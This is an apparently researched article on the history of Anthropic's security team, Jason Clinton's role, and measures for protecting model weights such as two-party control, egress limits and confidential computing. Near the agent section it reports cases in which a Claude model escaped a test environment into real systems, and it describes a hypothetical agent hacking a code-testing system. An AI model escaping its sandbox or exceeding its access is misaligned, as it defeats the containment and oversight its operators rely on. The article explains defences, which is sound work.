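# Anthropic's security team: its history and growth, and the role of Jason Clinton

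## Who protected Anthropic's systems before it had a security chief?

Anthropic is an American AI company, founded in 2021, that develops the Claude models. Jason Clinton became its first chief information security officer in April 2023, a date given in Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, a conference speaker's biography. Vitaly Gudanets, formerly of Netflix, replaced him in 2025, and Clinton is now the deputy. The handover is harder to date. *AI employees with 'memories' and company passwords are a year away* (Nolan, 2025) still gave Clinton the top title on 23 April 2025, and The Stack later reported that Gudanets had the job.

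A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems and data. Anthropic's security organisation also handles compliance, physical security and IT, according to the Databricks biography.

At an AI company, such a team most needs to protect the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored as files, and whoever copies the files can run the model. In 2022 a set of weights might take up only a few gigabytes and have cost millions of dollars to produce, which made it unusually valuable for its size. In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security in 2022, compared stealing weights to stealing the plans for the F-35 fighter. He said that Chinese spies who stole the plans still lacked the manufacturing know-how to build the aircraft, whereas someone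 with stolen weights needs little more than computers to run them on.

Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. The policy ties the development of more dangerous models to stricter protection of their weights. Before Clinton joined, the company had neither a CISO nor a published standard of this kind.

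### Two accounts of who did the work

In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish recalled that in 2022 he and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's co-founders, were the only members of the security team, and both were part time. Someone called Jarrah was helping him, and a few more people were working on the problem. Ladish remembered it as a nervous time, when he thought the company was nowhere near ready for the attackers it would face. According to his website, he did the work as a consultant through his own security firm, Gordian. He left Anthropic in 2022.

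Nova DasSarma's account is older and dates from the period it describes. On 31 March 2022 DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect, recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced her as the person responsible for information and computer security at Anthropic and for engineering its computer systems. DasSarma did not correct him, but when he asked what she was working on, she talked about getting enough computing power for experiments and making very large ones run. Later she said that she was leading the infrastructure side, and called security engineering closely related to it.

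The two accounts do not match. Ladish described a team of two that did not include DasSarma. DasSarma spent much of the interview on security but mentioned neither Ladish nor Mann. Perhaps they defined "the security team" differently, though neither said so. Both describe security as work that people combined with other duties.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the end of that year, describes a method for training Claude's predecessors. Its contribution statement credits DasSarma and Eli Tran-Johnson with managing the computer cluster used for the research. Mann is listed among those who helped with the cluster and among the core contributors to training the underlying models, which fits Ladish's memory of a co-founder who had only part of his time for security. The paper also thanks Ladish and a Jarrah Bloomfield, who is probably the Jarrah of Ladish's talk, for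 help and support, but it gives no role for either. The contribution statement has no heading for security.

### The attackers they had in mind

DasSarma sorted the likely thieves into individuals (including people inside the company), criminals and states, without ranking them. She had at first grouped criminals with corporate spies, since both are after money. She expected foreign intelligence services to become more interested as AI became more capable. Wiblin suggested that a respectable American company was unlikely to steal a rival's model because of the legal trouble that would follow, and DasSarma agreed.

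DasSarma agreed with Wiblin that no one had a reliable way to stop a very advanced, well-funded attacker. Her example was an attack that took over iPhones through a message the owner did not have to open. Ladish cited the same attack in his talk and named its maker, NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking software to governments. As a defence, DasSarma suggested giving phones as little access as possible or doing without them, but she thought either would be very hard in an organisation of any size.

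But the method she thought worked best doesn't take that kind of skill. An attacker makes friends with an employee at a party, talks his way into the building weeks later and plugs a USB stick into a computer. The employee doesn't have to be important. A guard whose phone connects to the office wifi is enough, and people with the most access are often the hardest to fool.

In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker Nvidia. According to Ladish, the group got in using only social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. DasSarma doubted that a company as large as Nvidia could have prevented it. She thought a small company was safer because it has fewer people who might be tricked or turn against it, and she recommended background checks for the same reason. Anthropic had that advantage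 in 2022, but it also had very few people to notice if something went wrong.

### How the early defences worked

When Wiblin asked what would make an attacker choose another target, DasSarma began with laptops. She said a company should give its staff machines that it owns and controls, preferably all of one type. If every employee has a centrally managed MacBook with an encrypted disk, an attack on a weakness in Windows achieves nothing, and the company can decide which programs the machines run and which websites they open. An employee who opens an infected file from an online shop will also probably do so on a personal computer, so the attacker still has to find a way to the work laptop. DasSarma counted company devices among the important steps in setting up Anthropic's systems, but the MacBooks were her illustration, and she did not say what the staff actually used.

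Anthropic also did without a trusted office network. In the traditional arrangement, an employee who connects to the company's network, either at a desk or from home through an encrypted link, can open shared files without further proof of identity. An intruder who gets onto that network can do the same, which is why the guard's phone matters. The alternative, which DasSarma associated with Google's BeyondCorp system, is to require proof of identity for every request for a file or service, wherever it comes from, including the office wifi.

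Constant identity checks would be tedious if each service had its own password, and people with many passwords tend to reuse them. Anthropic therefore used single sign-on, which lets employees reach other services by logging in to one company account. A stolen login could then give access to many services, so the account needs strong protection. DasSarma did not say how Anthropic protected these accounts, but her general advice was to add a hardware key, a small device that proves the user is physically present. Its proof is valid only for the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot capture a proof that works there.

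For the weights themselves, she described measures that a company can take, and it would be wrong to read them as a list of what Anthropic had in place:

- Limit the number of people who can reach the weights directly. Fewer accounts are then worth stealing, and fewer insiders are in a position to leak.
- Raise an alert on unusual access. If all the staff are in San Francisco and someone asks for files from Omaha, Nebraska, software should flag the request. (A thief using an employee's own laptop in San Francisco would not set off this particular alarm.)
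- Move old copies out of reach. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and a company can encrypt these and put them in storage that takes hours to restore, with an alarm on any attempt to do so.

DasSarma did attribute one more piece of work to Anthropic, where colleagues had put considerable effort into better sandboxes, which are closed environments where code can run without touching anything else. Researchers test a model's programming ability by running the code it writes, and DasSarma thought the standard setup for such tests isolated that code poorly, so a faulty or hostile program might reach the network. Sandboxes are meant here to limit what the model might do, but they also help protect against an outsider who has slipped malicious code into the system.

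Starting remotely made some of this easier. Anthropic was founded during the pandemic, and its staff worked from home on networks the company did not control. It could not rely on a trusted office network, so it had to identify people individually from the start, and DasSarma said that remote work had helped push this policy forward. An older company would have had to replace a system its staff already relied on. Remote work also had a drawback, since some protections depend on controlling a building. DasSarma expected physical security to become quite important, and said she would not be surprised if Anthropic one day had to restrict remote work or physical access to its models.

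Ladish said that while he was on the team, he kept adding controls but had no good way to tell what they achieved. An engineer who keeps servers running can measure how many hours they were down, but a security engineer who sees no sign of a break-in may have kept attackers out, missed them, or not yet faced a serious attempt.

"If we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen," DasSarma told 80,000 Hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to learn and do a wide range of tasks. She was talking about a hypothetical, far more powerful model and about the state of computer security generally. She could not think of a case of anyone stealing a model, from Anthropic or anywhere else. Wiblin asked whether companies should then refrain from training models whose theft would be disastrous. DasSarma accepted that the difficulty of securing such models was a reason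 not to train them, but she expected people to build them anyway. She therefore thought it worth developing defences, above all ways of noticing an attack in progress, which could at least keep a model contained for longer. She also thought that engineers, given enough years, could build systems mathematically proven to be free of certain kinds of flaw.

### Too few people to hire

The team was small partly because Anthropic had not yet hired everyone it wanted. DasSarma said the company was short of people for some of its infrastructure work and could easily take on four or five more to do work like hers. It was also looking for security engineers, ideally with experience of large systems. She wanted people who see how to get round a barrier, and was wary of those who think mainly about passing audits, because an attacker does not care whether the company has followed the prescribed steps.

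In 2022, Ladish and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website whose readers include many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Ladish later said the post was about which big problems information security might help solve, and that one of them was protecting companies from state-backed hackers. Part of his job at the time was to find more people willing to work on this.

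In a career review for 80,000 Hours, to which Ladish contributed, Jarrah Bloomfield explained why security specialists were in short supply. People concerned with catastrophic risks had underrated security as a career. Small organisations could often afford only one specialist, and were poor places for a beginner to learn. A commenter on the review added that many security professionals do not try to defend against states, so experience at an ordinary company was not always the right kind. Newcomers also could not fill the gap quickly. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *AI security*, still says that it is much easier for a security expert to learn about AI than for others to become good at security in a short time.

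Around the time Clinton arrived, Anthropic advertised for an *Engineering Manager, Security* to direct its security engineers and "build the foundation for how the team operates". The ad survives as a copy on a job board without an exact date, so Anthropic may have posted it shortly before April 2023 or under Clinton. It describes security as central to Anthropic's work and "not as an afterthought". But the ad was written to recruit, and Ladish remembered two people working part time on security a year or so earlier, which is a reason to read that description as an ambition. Neither he nor DasSarma named anyone who worked on security full time before Clinton came.

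## What did Jason Clinton set out to protect first?

Clinton came to Anthropic after eleven years at Google, where he worked on ChromeOS, the operating system for Google's laptops, and the payment service Android Pay. In his last job there, he led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser. Databricks describes that job as defence against advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for attackers, usually state-backed, who break in quietly and stay for months or years.

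The systems that produce a browser are an obvious target for such a group, because malicious code added there could reach everyone who installs the next update. Anthropic had a similar problem, because a few of its internal systems held something a foreign government might spend years trying to get. The part-time team of 2022 had expected such attackers but had no reliable way to stop them.

"There are no AI security experts," Clinton told VentureBeat in December 2023, so he wanted to hire the best security engineers who were willing to learn fast. They had to learn fast because new chips and computer clusters arrived so often that what was true one month had changed by the next.

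### Why the weights came first

When interviewed, Clinton had been in the job for nine months and was one of three senior leaders reporting to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. His small team handled everything from data to physical security for a company of about 300 people. Yet he said he spent "almost half of my time as a CISO" thinking about protecting the model weights, which he called "that one file". He said the file had the highest priority in the organisation and received the most security resources. This is his own estimate, and he gave no budget or headcount figures.

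Clinton told VentureBeat that Anthropic worried much more about the technology spreading to people who would misuse it, such as criminals, terrorist groups and well-funded states, than about losing valuable intellectual property. He knew that some people thought the goal was simply to protect that property. If a thief runs a copy of a model on his own computers, the company can't cut him off as it could a customer who misuses the model through its website.

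The same article gives the commercial reason, from a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Weights combine the results of expensive computing, data collection and research, so a thief gets the whole model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Both reasons justify the same protections, so what the team built cannot show which reason mattered more.

VentureBeat also spoke to defenders of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts such models, said that security usually comes from openness, because anyone can inspect the product and find its faults. A policy brief from Stanford credited open models with increasing competition and innovation, and found little evidence so far that they added to the risks from closed models or older technology. Heather Frase of Georgetown University said that a flaw in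 an open-source operating system mostly hurts the people who chose to install it, whereas open weights can hurt outsiders, such as victims of scams that use a faked voice or face.

Most of this concerns whether companies should be free to publish weights, and a company can support that freedom while still guarding the weights it keeps private. In 2023, for example, Meta released its Llama 2 model openly and promised to restrict access to its unreleased frontier models. Clinton agreed that the open models available at the time did not pose the biggest risks.

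William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He said it was "too late" to worry about leaks because people knew how to train models and the open ones were catching up quickly. If he was right, guarding the weights only delays others from getting comparable models. By 2026 Clinton was publicly estimating how long that delay would be.

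### How the protections work

On 25 July 2023, three months after Clinton arrived, Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security*, its recommendations for protecting advanced models. It begins with two-party control, which the company compared to a vault that opens only when two people turn two keys. Nobody has standing access to the most important systems. An engineer must ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a business reason. A dishonest employee therefore cannot act alone, and a hacker with one stolen login faces much the same obstacle. These protections depend on the colleague reading the request before approving it. Anthropic wanted the rule on every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and said that even a young company had the means to adopt it.

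The company's other main recommendation was that developers follow two existing sets of rules for building software, the Secure Software Development Framework from the American standards agency NIST and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Under such rules, a developer records which code went into a program and which system assembled it, and can check the finished product against that record before using it. Anthropic argued that producing a model is almost identical to producing software, so the same kind of record could link a model in use to the company that made it. If someone secretly altered the model along the way, it would no longer match the record.

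Anthropic also wanted governments to push the industry in this direction. A 2021 executive order had made secure development a condition of federal contracts, and Anthropic pointed out that software companies then invested heavily in it. It suggested the same condition for AI companies and the cloud providers that host their models. It also proposed treating the AI sector somewhat like critical infrastructure, with laboratories sharing information about threats with the government, as banks do.

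Anthropic had not yet fully followed this advice. The statement says the company "is implementing" two-party controls and the two software standards, and that more capable models would need stronger measures.

One such measure relied on the size of the weights, which had grown from a few gigabytes to terabytes. Part of a file is of little use to a thief, so Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, proposed limiting how fast data can leave the cluster where the company trains its models. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a terabyte, which would give the defenders time to notice. Warr said that such a limit need not slow down the researchers. He presented the idea at a workshop in San Francisco on 14 and 15 May 2024, which Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) summarises. Foresight Institute also lists Clinton as a presenter.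 Anthropic later named two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data among its security measures.

Clinton himself advocated confidential computing, hardware that shields data while a computer is using it. In a 2024 talk, *Securing AI at the Frontier*, he recommended it as a defense against insiders and gave Amazon's Nitro system as an example. He discussed it again that December in an episode of the podcast AI Confidential, *Protecting Our Future from AI With Jason Clinton (Anthropic)*.

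Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on its way across a network. To run a model, however, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and at that moment an administrator of the machine might be able to copy them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains how the hardware closes this gap:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key.
2. The machine produces evidence of which hardware and software it is running, a step called attestation.
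3. The owner's system checks the evidence. Only if everything is as it should be can the machine fetch the encrypted weights and receive the key.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside a sealed area of memory, which neither its operating system nor its administrators can read.

Anthropic worked with the security company Irregular on the design of such a system, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out the principles. It covers the privacy of users' conversations as well as the weights. The paper is a guide to building such a system, not a report that Anthropic runs its models on one. Using such a system everywhere would be difficult because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 noted that Google's AI chips did not yet support the technique, and that weights are only as safe as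 the least secure chip they run on.

### AI colleagues as a new kind of insider

By May 2024, Clinton had begun to speak publicly about broader security questions. That month he joined the security heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), a podcast about how language models change attack and defence in general. In April 2025 he warned other companies about their own AI systems, saying that "virtual employees" would begin to appear on corporate networks within a year (Axios, *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*, 2025).

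Companies already used agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task on their own, but mostly for one narrow job such as answering alerts about suspicious emails. A virtual employee would have its own memories, a role in the company, and an account with a password. Clinton said that nobody had settled how to secure such an account, how much of the network it should be able to reach, or who would be responsible for what the agent did. He imagined an agent that works on a task for a couple of weeks and, in the process, hacks the system where the company tests new code. A human who did this would be punished, but it is unclear whom to hold responsible when an agent does it.

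Later that year, in a Las Vegas talk titled *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, Clinton (2025) explained why he had come to see agents as insiders. Companies used to give a program a narrow account for one purpose. But an agent that makes slides may need a virtual desktop, a web browser and an office account, which together give it the access a person would have. Staff also tend to collect permissions as colleagues come to trust them, and he expected agents to do the same.

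Clinton proposed monitoring agents with software that would learn their normal behaviour and alert the security team when an agent departed from it. Earlier tools of this kind had failed because they raised too many false alarms, but he thought monitoring was more likely to succeed than prevention because companies were installing agents too fast to build proper barriers first. This was a considerable change from the advice of 2023, which was mostly about barriers.

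Clinton had also lost some faith in code review, a standard defence against a rogue employee in which one engineer approves another's work. He guessed that human review was "maybe 25% effective", because reviewers approve whatever looks too complicated. A model that caught half the problems would be an improvement. In a statement to OASIS (2025), a standards body whose board he hoped to join, he called for guidelines on AI-assisted reviews. He estimated that Claude already wrote 80 to 90% of Anthropic's code, so Claude might end up reviewing its own work and could miss the same problems again. Clinton did not discuss this risk in the talk.

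The one-year forecast Clinton gave Axios ran out in April 2026. In Las Vegas he was more cautious, expecting start-ups to offer "early" and "rough" AI colleagues in eight or nine months and a wider effect on the economy after 18 to 36 months. The security problem did arrive. In June 2026 the data security company Rubrik began general sales of a product for controlling Claude agents and recovering from damage they might do, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rubrik turns its platform into an AI agent* (2026). Clinton spoke at Rubrik's conference the same day, as Rubrik (2026) had announced. Anthropic's list of announcements, *Security*, includes a July 2026 report on three cases in which a Claude model got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered real systems. Anthropic's engineers had been building sandboxes to prevent this sort of escape since 2022.

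This evidence concerns agents in general, and it contains fewer signs of AI systems working as full colleagues, with names and places in team meetings. How to identify agents was also unsettled, and the Linux Foundation was still proposing a method in June 2026. Clinton was right that companies would soon have to supervise AI systems with broad access, but probably too early in expecting them to resemble staff so closely.

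### When attackers get the same tools

In the 2023 interview, Clinton also worried that attackers would find software flaws far more easily. He predicted that within a year or two companies would install security fixes every day, rather than monthly as most were used to doing. Flaws did become far easier to find with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in early April 2026, which proved very good at finding and exploiting them. Clinton said this ability was an unintended result of training the model to write better code.

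On 24 June 2026, at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco, Clinton estimated that open-weight models would gain advanced hacking abilities in 7 to 10 months. Anyone could then download one and use it without supervision. He urged organisations to use that time to fix flaws faster and to check identity at every step, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on the speech.

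Clinton was optimistic about what would follow. In the abstract for the speech, Clinton (2026) wrote that software would stop shipping with security bugs in two to five years, because every developer would have a model like Mythos check the code before release. He called this the "permanent defender advantage". His prediction assumes that every developer will buy the kind of product Anthropic sells. His two estimates also imply a period of at least 14 months, and perhaps more than four years, in which attackers have powerful tools and new software still has security bugs.

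The weights remained central to this argument. Clinton wrote that if the weights of such a model leaked, "the advantage inverts overnight". But he estimated that open models would catch up with Mythos in less than a year, so a thief would gain only a head start. A few months may matter a great deal to a defender, and the company has to secure that time again with each new model.

Clinton's estimate was shorter than that of Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Clark expected other companies to match Mythos in a few months and Chinese open-weight models to follow a year to a year and a half later. That would put the Chinese models between spring 2027 and early 2028. Clinton's estimate, counted from his speech, covers late January to late April 2027,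 a period that has not yet begun as of December 2026.

The signs so far favour the shorter estimate, and some observers thought even that was too long. Two days after the speech, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had already made the debate about restricting access to Mythos irrelevant. Aspen Digital reviewed the months since April and found that open-weight models, together with the software that directs them, were approaching parity with Anthropic's closed models. In July the newsletter Resilient Cyber cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI had matched Anthropic on particular cybersecurity tests. The gap was clearly closing, although a model that matches another on some tests may not match it in a real attack.

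Defenders have been slower to benefit. Aspen Digital found that the new models had greatly sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Faster repair is the part of Clinton's 2023 forecast that has not come true. In October 2026, after its partners in Project Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities, Anthropic (2026) said that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It began offering free scans to open-source projects and on-site engineers to the operators of power grids and water systems.

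## How did the team grow, and where does it sit in the company?

Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to "a few dozen people" in February 2024. Ladish, describing the team from outside, gave the second figure in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* and said it would soon double. He also mentioned a reading group that Clinton ran to train security engineers, which may have eased the shortage of people to hire.

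In May 2024, Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees worked in "security-adjacent areas". The company had about 300 employees when VentureBeat interviewed Clinton the previous December, and 8% of 300 is 24 people. Anthropic was growing, so the number in May was probably higher. If it had 450 employees by then, the number would have been 36, which is close to Ladish's "few dozen".

But the two figures measure different groups. "Security-adjacent" can include people outside the security team, such as an infrastructure engineer who builds access controls. The team was therefore probably smaller than 8% of the company, which makes it unlikely that the doubling Ladish expected had happened by May. Even at 8%, a team of 72 would mean a company of 900, three times Anthropic's size in December.

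Anthropic expected the share to rise as its models became more valuable to attackers, so multiplying later headcounts by 8% would be misleading. Job advertisements from the period of later growth show which skills the company wanted, but not how many people it hired.

### From one engineering team to many specialists

Around the time Clinton arrived, Anthropic was looking for a manager to lead a "small but growing security engineering team". The manager would harden systems against attack, assess risks, shape company policy and find ways to measure whether the team was meeting its goals. Ladish had lacked good measures of this in 2022. The company wanted 15 years of experience and offered $375,000 to $450,000 a year, but did not ask for formal certificates or a degree.

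By 2025 the team was hiring for more specialized roles. The Stack reported openings in incident response, cloud security architecture, and the security of containers and virtual machines, which keep programs separate when they share a computer.

In 2026 Anthropic also wanted engineers who would hand much of their routine work to Claude. The company first published *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025), an ad for a senior role, in January 2025. In the version online in August 2026, Anthropic called Claude the team's "primary tool across every part of the job". Claude searches the company's code for flaws, judges whether an attacker could exploit them and drafts the fixes. It also does the first review of reports from the bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Engineers take the difficult reports and decide which problems matter most.

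The ad assigns the human engineer to review Claude's repairs. Clinton had little faith in human code review, so this final check does not guarantee much by itself. Anthropic also wanted Claude to recommend which reviews of new designs needed a human. If Claude wrongly treats a risky design as routine, the engineers may never look at it closely.

In May 2024 Anthropic named the takeover of an insider's device as its highest risk. By August 2026 it needed a separate group to secure its employees' equipment. *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), published that month, is an ad for someone to protect laptops, phones, staff accounts and collaboration tools. The engineer would make sure that staff reach company systems only from devices Anthropic manages, and that each device is tied to the right person.

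This resembles DasSarma's advice from 2022, except that she had preferred a single type of machine, while the new engineer would have to secure macOS, Windows, Linux and ChromeOS. Anthropic wanted software to handle routine changes, such as adjusting a person's access when they join, change teams or leave. Claude would help sort the requests that still needed review. Doing all this by hand would have required the security team to grow as fast as the company, which was hiring quickly.

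### What each team protects

Anthropic's *Security Teams*, a guide for job candidates that was online in April 2026, sets out the technical side of the organisation.

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Application security | Reviews new designs, tracks flaws in Anthropic's software until engineers fix them, and runs the bug bounty programme |
| Infrastructure security | Protects cloud accounts and computer clusters, and controls which data can leave the network |
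| Developer security | Protects software on its way from an engineer's computer to the machines that run it |
| Identity and secrets | Manages the accounts, passwords and digital keys that give people and programs access |
| Secure frameworks | Writes shared code for encryption and permissions, so that other engineers need not write their own |
| Detection and response | Collects records of activity, builds alarms and investigates attacks by outsiders and insiders |
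| Hardware security | Protects operating systems and firmware, the low-level software built into machines |

The guide also lists compliance, and IT and corporate work, without describing them. Anthropic's job ad for a *Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector* places the compliance team inside the security department. The team works out what regulators, customers and the wider industry expect on security and AI safety, then advises colleagues. It also tries to influence those expectations where industry norms are still forming.

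Several of these teams share responsibility for the model weights. Identity and secrets comes closest to owning them, since it runs the systems that decide who can reach the weights, customer data and training data. A thief who got past those controls would still have to move the files out through a network that infrastructure security oversees. That team would also handle the limits on outgoing data that Warr proposed in 2024. Hardware security has to verify that the machine holding the weights is running the right software. If someone has tampered with the firmware, the protections that run on top of it may be useless, because they depend on the machine reporting its own condition accurately.

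The identity and secrets team also has to manage AI agents, which Clinton described as a new kind of insider. Anthropic was adapting its access systems for agents that work alone for hours on research and other tasks. An agent may need different permissions for each task, while an employee's can stay much the same for months. The team wants to give each agent only the access it needs, and only for as long as necessary.

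The candidate guide is on a public web-hosting service rather than Anthropic's own site, although the company's official job ads warn applicants to be careful with emails from other domains. The guide is consistent with the official ads on application security, and its list of teams fits the vacancies The Stack reported in 2025. The details of teams such as secure frameworks and hardware security come from the guide.

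### How candidates get in

The guide lists five stages for engineers who will not manage others:

1. A coding interview.
2. An interview on designing a secure and reliable system.
3. A presentation of a technical project the candidate has worked on.
4. A set of video interviews over two days, with more technical questions and a discussion of teamwork.
5. Conversations with professional references.

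Candidates for engineering manager skip the separate coding interview. They first discuss examples of their leadership, then present a technical project. Later interviews cover managing people and designing secure systems, and the company again speaks to references. Anthropic says it may change or add to these stages.

The process mostly tests whether people can build things, which fits DasSarma's wish for engineers who were not preoccupied with audits. She had also recommended background checks. The guide does not list any, but employers often run them after making an offer, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic does not run them.

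### Who is in charge

Clinton reported directly to Amodei at the end of 2023. Two later appointments changed that arrangement. The first was Gudanets, who became Anthropic's CISO after nearly four years in the same job at Netflix, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. He had joined Netflix in November 2021, according to Billington CyberSummit, so he probably moved in the second half of 2025. In a LinkedIn post that The Stack quoted, he said he would strengthen the company's security, protect its research and help AI development happen safely.

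Gudanets and Clinton have similar backgrounds, although Gudanets had run larger organisations. Before Netflix, he spent nearly 13 years at Google, where he became a vice president of security engineering responsible for protecting the infrastructure and applications behind its global services. *Vitaly Gudanets*, an undated profile from the venture capital firm Lightspeed, gives this history and lists him as an operating partner, but does not mention Anthropic. Most of Lightspeed's operating partners and similar advisers are not its employees, so he could hold the role alongside a full-time job elsewhere.

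Clinton stayed on as deputy, and his published biography still listed him as deputy in August 2026. It describes him as guiding strategy across almost the whole security organisation, so Gudanets's arrival does not seem to have confined him to one part of it. How the two men divide the work is less clear.

In the other appointment, Rahul Patil, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at Anthropic. Anthropic said he would oversee engineering across product, computing, infrastructure, data science and security, as well as the systems that run Claude for customers. He took over the title from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who became chief architect and continued to lead the first, largest stage of model training.

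The announcement therefore put security under the chief technology officer, but it did not name the CISO or specify who reports to whom. If Gudanets reports to Patil, the head of security is one step further from the chief executive than Clinton was in 2023. One argument for this arrangement is that Patil also manages many of the engineers who have to adopt new controls, so he can settle disagreements between them and the security team without going to Amodei. The drawback is that Patil is also responsible for delivering products and computing capacity on time. When a security measure would delay a launch, he has to weigh the delay against the security benefit, and Amodei may not hear about the conflict.

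### Teams with similar jobs and names

Several groups at Anthropic that deal with attackers or dangerous uses of AI are easy to mistake for the security team. One of them, Safeguards, works to stop users from misusing Claude, such as by asking it for help with a scam, while the security team handles attempts to copy Claude's weights. Safeguards recruits for its own roles, such as the one in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026).

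"Threat intelligence" is more confusing because Anthropic uses the term for work with different aims. The Threat Intelligence team looks for people who misuse Claude and tries to disrupt them. Its cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) range from a network of fake dating apps to surveillance systems built to identify dissidents. The security team has its own specialists, who study attackers that might break into Anthropic. A job-board summary of one such role, Effective Altruism's *Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence*, mentions state-backed and advanced criminal groups that target AI laboratories. A group that used Claude to plan attacks and also tried to break into Anthropic's systems could concern both teams.

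The Frontier Red Team studies what Anthropic's models can do. In May 2024 Anthropic said that this team and its alignment researchers were working out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. They also advised the people building those safeguards on which risks to address. Their findings can therefore set a deadline for the security team, which has to have stronger protection for a new model's weights ready if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability.

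### Guards, executives and protesters

In 2022 DasSarma expected physical security to become important. By November 2025 the security department included a Global Safety, Intelligence and Security team, according to Anthropic's job ad *Protective Intelligence Specialist*. The team protects people and buildings and handles travel, events, investigations and crises. Anthropic's *Security Development Project Specialist* describes a role planning the security of new offices around the world.

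The guards at the San Francisco offices earn far less than the engineers. Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that the guards who patrol Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites authorised a strike over pay around the start of September 2026. Their union's president said they earn $22 an hour, or about $46,000 a year for full-time work. The application security role starts at $320,000. Anthropic told its employees it would be best to work from home. DasSarma had given guards as an example of employees an attacker might find useful.

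Boguslaw's article mainly reported that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to follow activists who object to how fast companies are developing AI. His evidence included an August 2026 ad for an enterprise intelligence specialist, paying $180,000 to $230,000. The specialist would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats to the company, and Anthropic listed activism as one of these threats, alongside terrorism, crime and states that target AI companies. The work would include collecting information from public sources about particular people, groups and events.

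Anthropic's official job ad for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, online in June 2026, already included activism in a very similar list. The lead would build a programme to study threats to the organisation as a whole and hire analysts for it. A separate protective intelligence team assesses individuals and groups who might harm Anthropic's staff.

Activism is usually legal, unlike terrorism and crime, which are also on the list. An analyst might need to know that a march will block an office entrance, or that a group is planning to break in. But the job description could also cover monitoring a peaceful campaign group for months. Anthropic did not explain in the June ad what monitoring it considers acceptable, although it asked the lead to promote "ethical judgment" among the analysts.

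Boguslaw also drew on a 2025 podcast in which Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an executive's visit to a large city the year before. Samdesk, a company that sends alerts about developing events, warned his team that protesters had moved their demonstration earlier. The team had about an hour to change the executive's route and bring them into their hotel through a service entrance. In the remarks Boguslaw quoted, Ellison did not say what the protest was about, so it may not have been about AI.

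Another Anthropic security manager said on the podcast that the aim was to become "proactive and predictive and preventative". Boguslaw called this a "pre-crime" approach, but the manager could also have been describing ordinary precautions, such as checking for protests before a trip. Anthropic's statement to *The Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 is stronger evidence that it tracks particular people. The company said that it tracked "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" so that it could notice early if someone was becoming more dangerous. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company had reported to police.

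In one case, Anthropic reported a man to police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The company told police that the man was going to kill everyone there, but it would not give them the messages, citing its internal policy. Police did not arrest him, and he later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. The case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgement, since police had to assess the threat without seeing the conversation. Because it involved an apparent threat of violence, it is little evidence of how the company treats protesters.

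Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic in that case. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies could face serious legal liability if they stayed silent and a crime followed. He also thought that growing public hostility would push them to report too many people, including some the police should not be targeting. The technology writer Brian Merchant mocked Anthropic for developing an "in-house, real-time surveillance system" to help executives avoid the public, although the protest alert had come from Samdesk.

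Boguslaw's broader worry was that if the US government classed AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, companies such as Anthropic could receive more intelligence from federal agencies and have more influence over whom those agencies regard as a threat. He feared that the authorities might come to treat ordinary opponents of AI as extremists, though the ads and the podcast do not show that this has happened. He also saw a conflict with Anthropic's refusal earlier in 2026 to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

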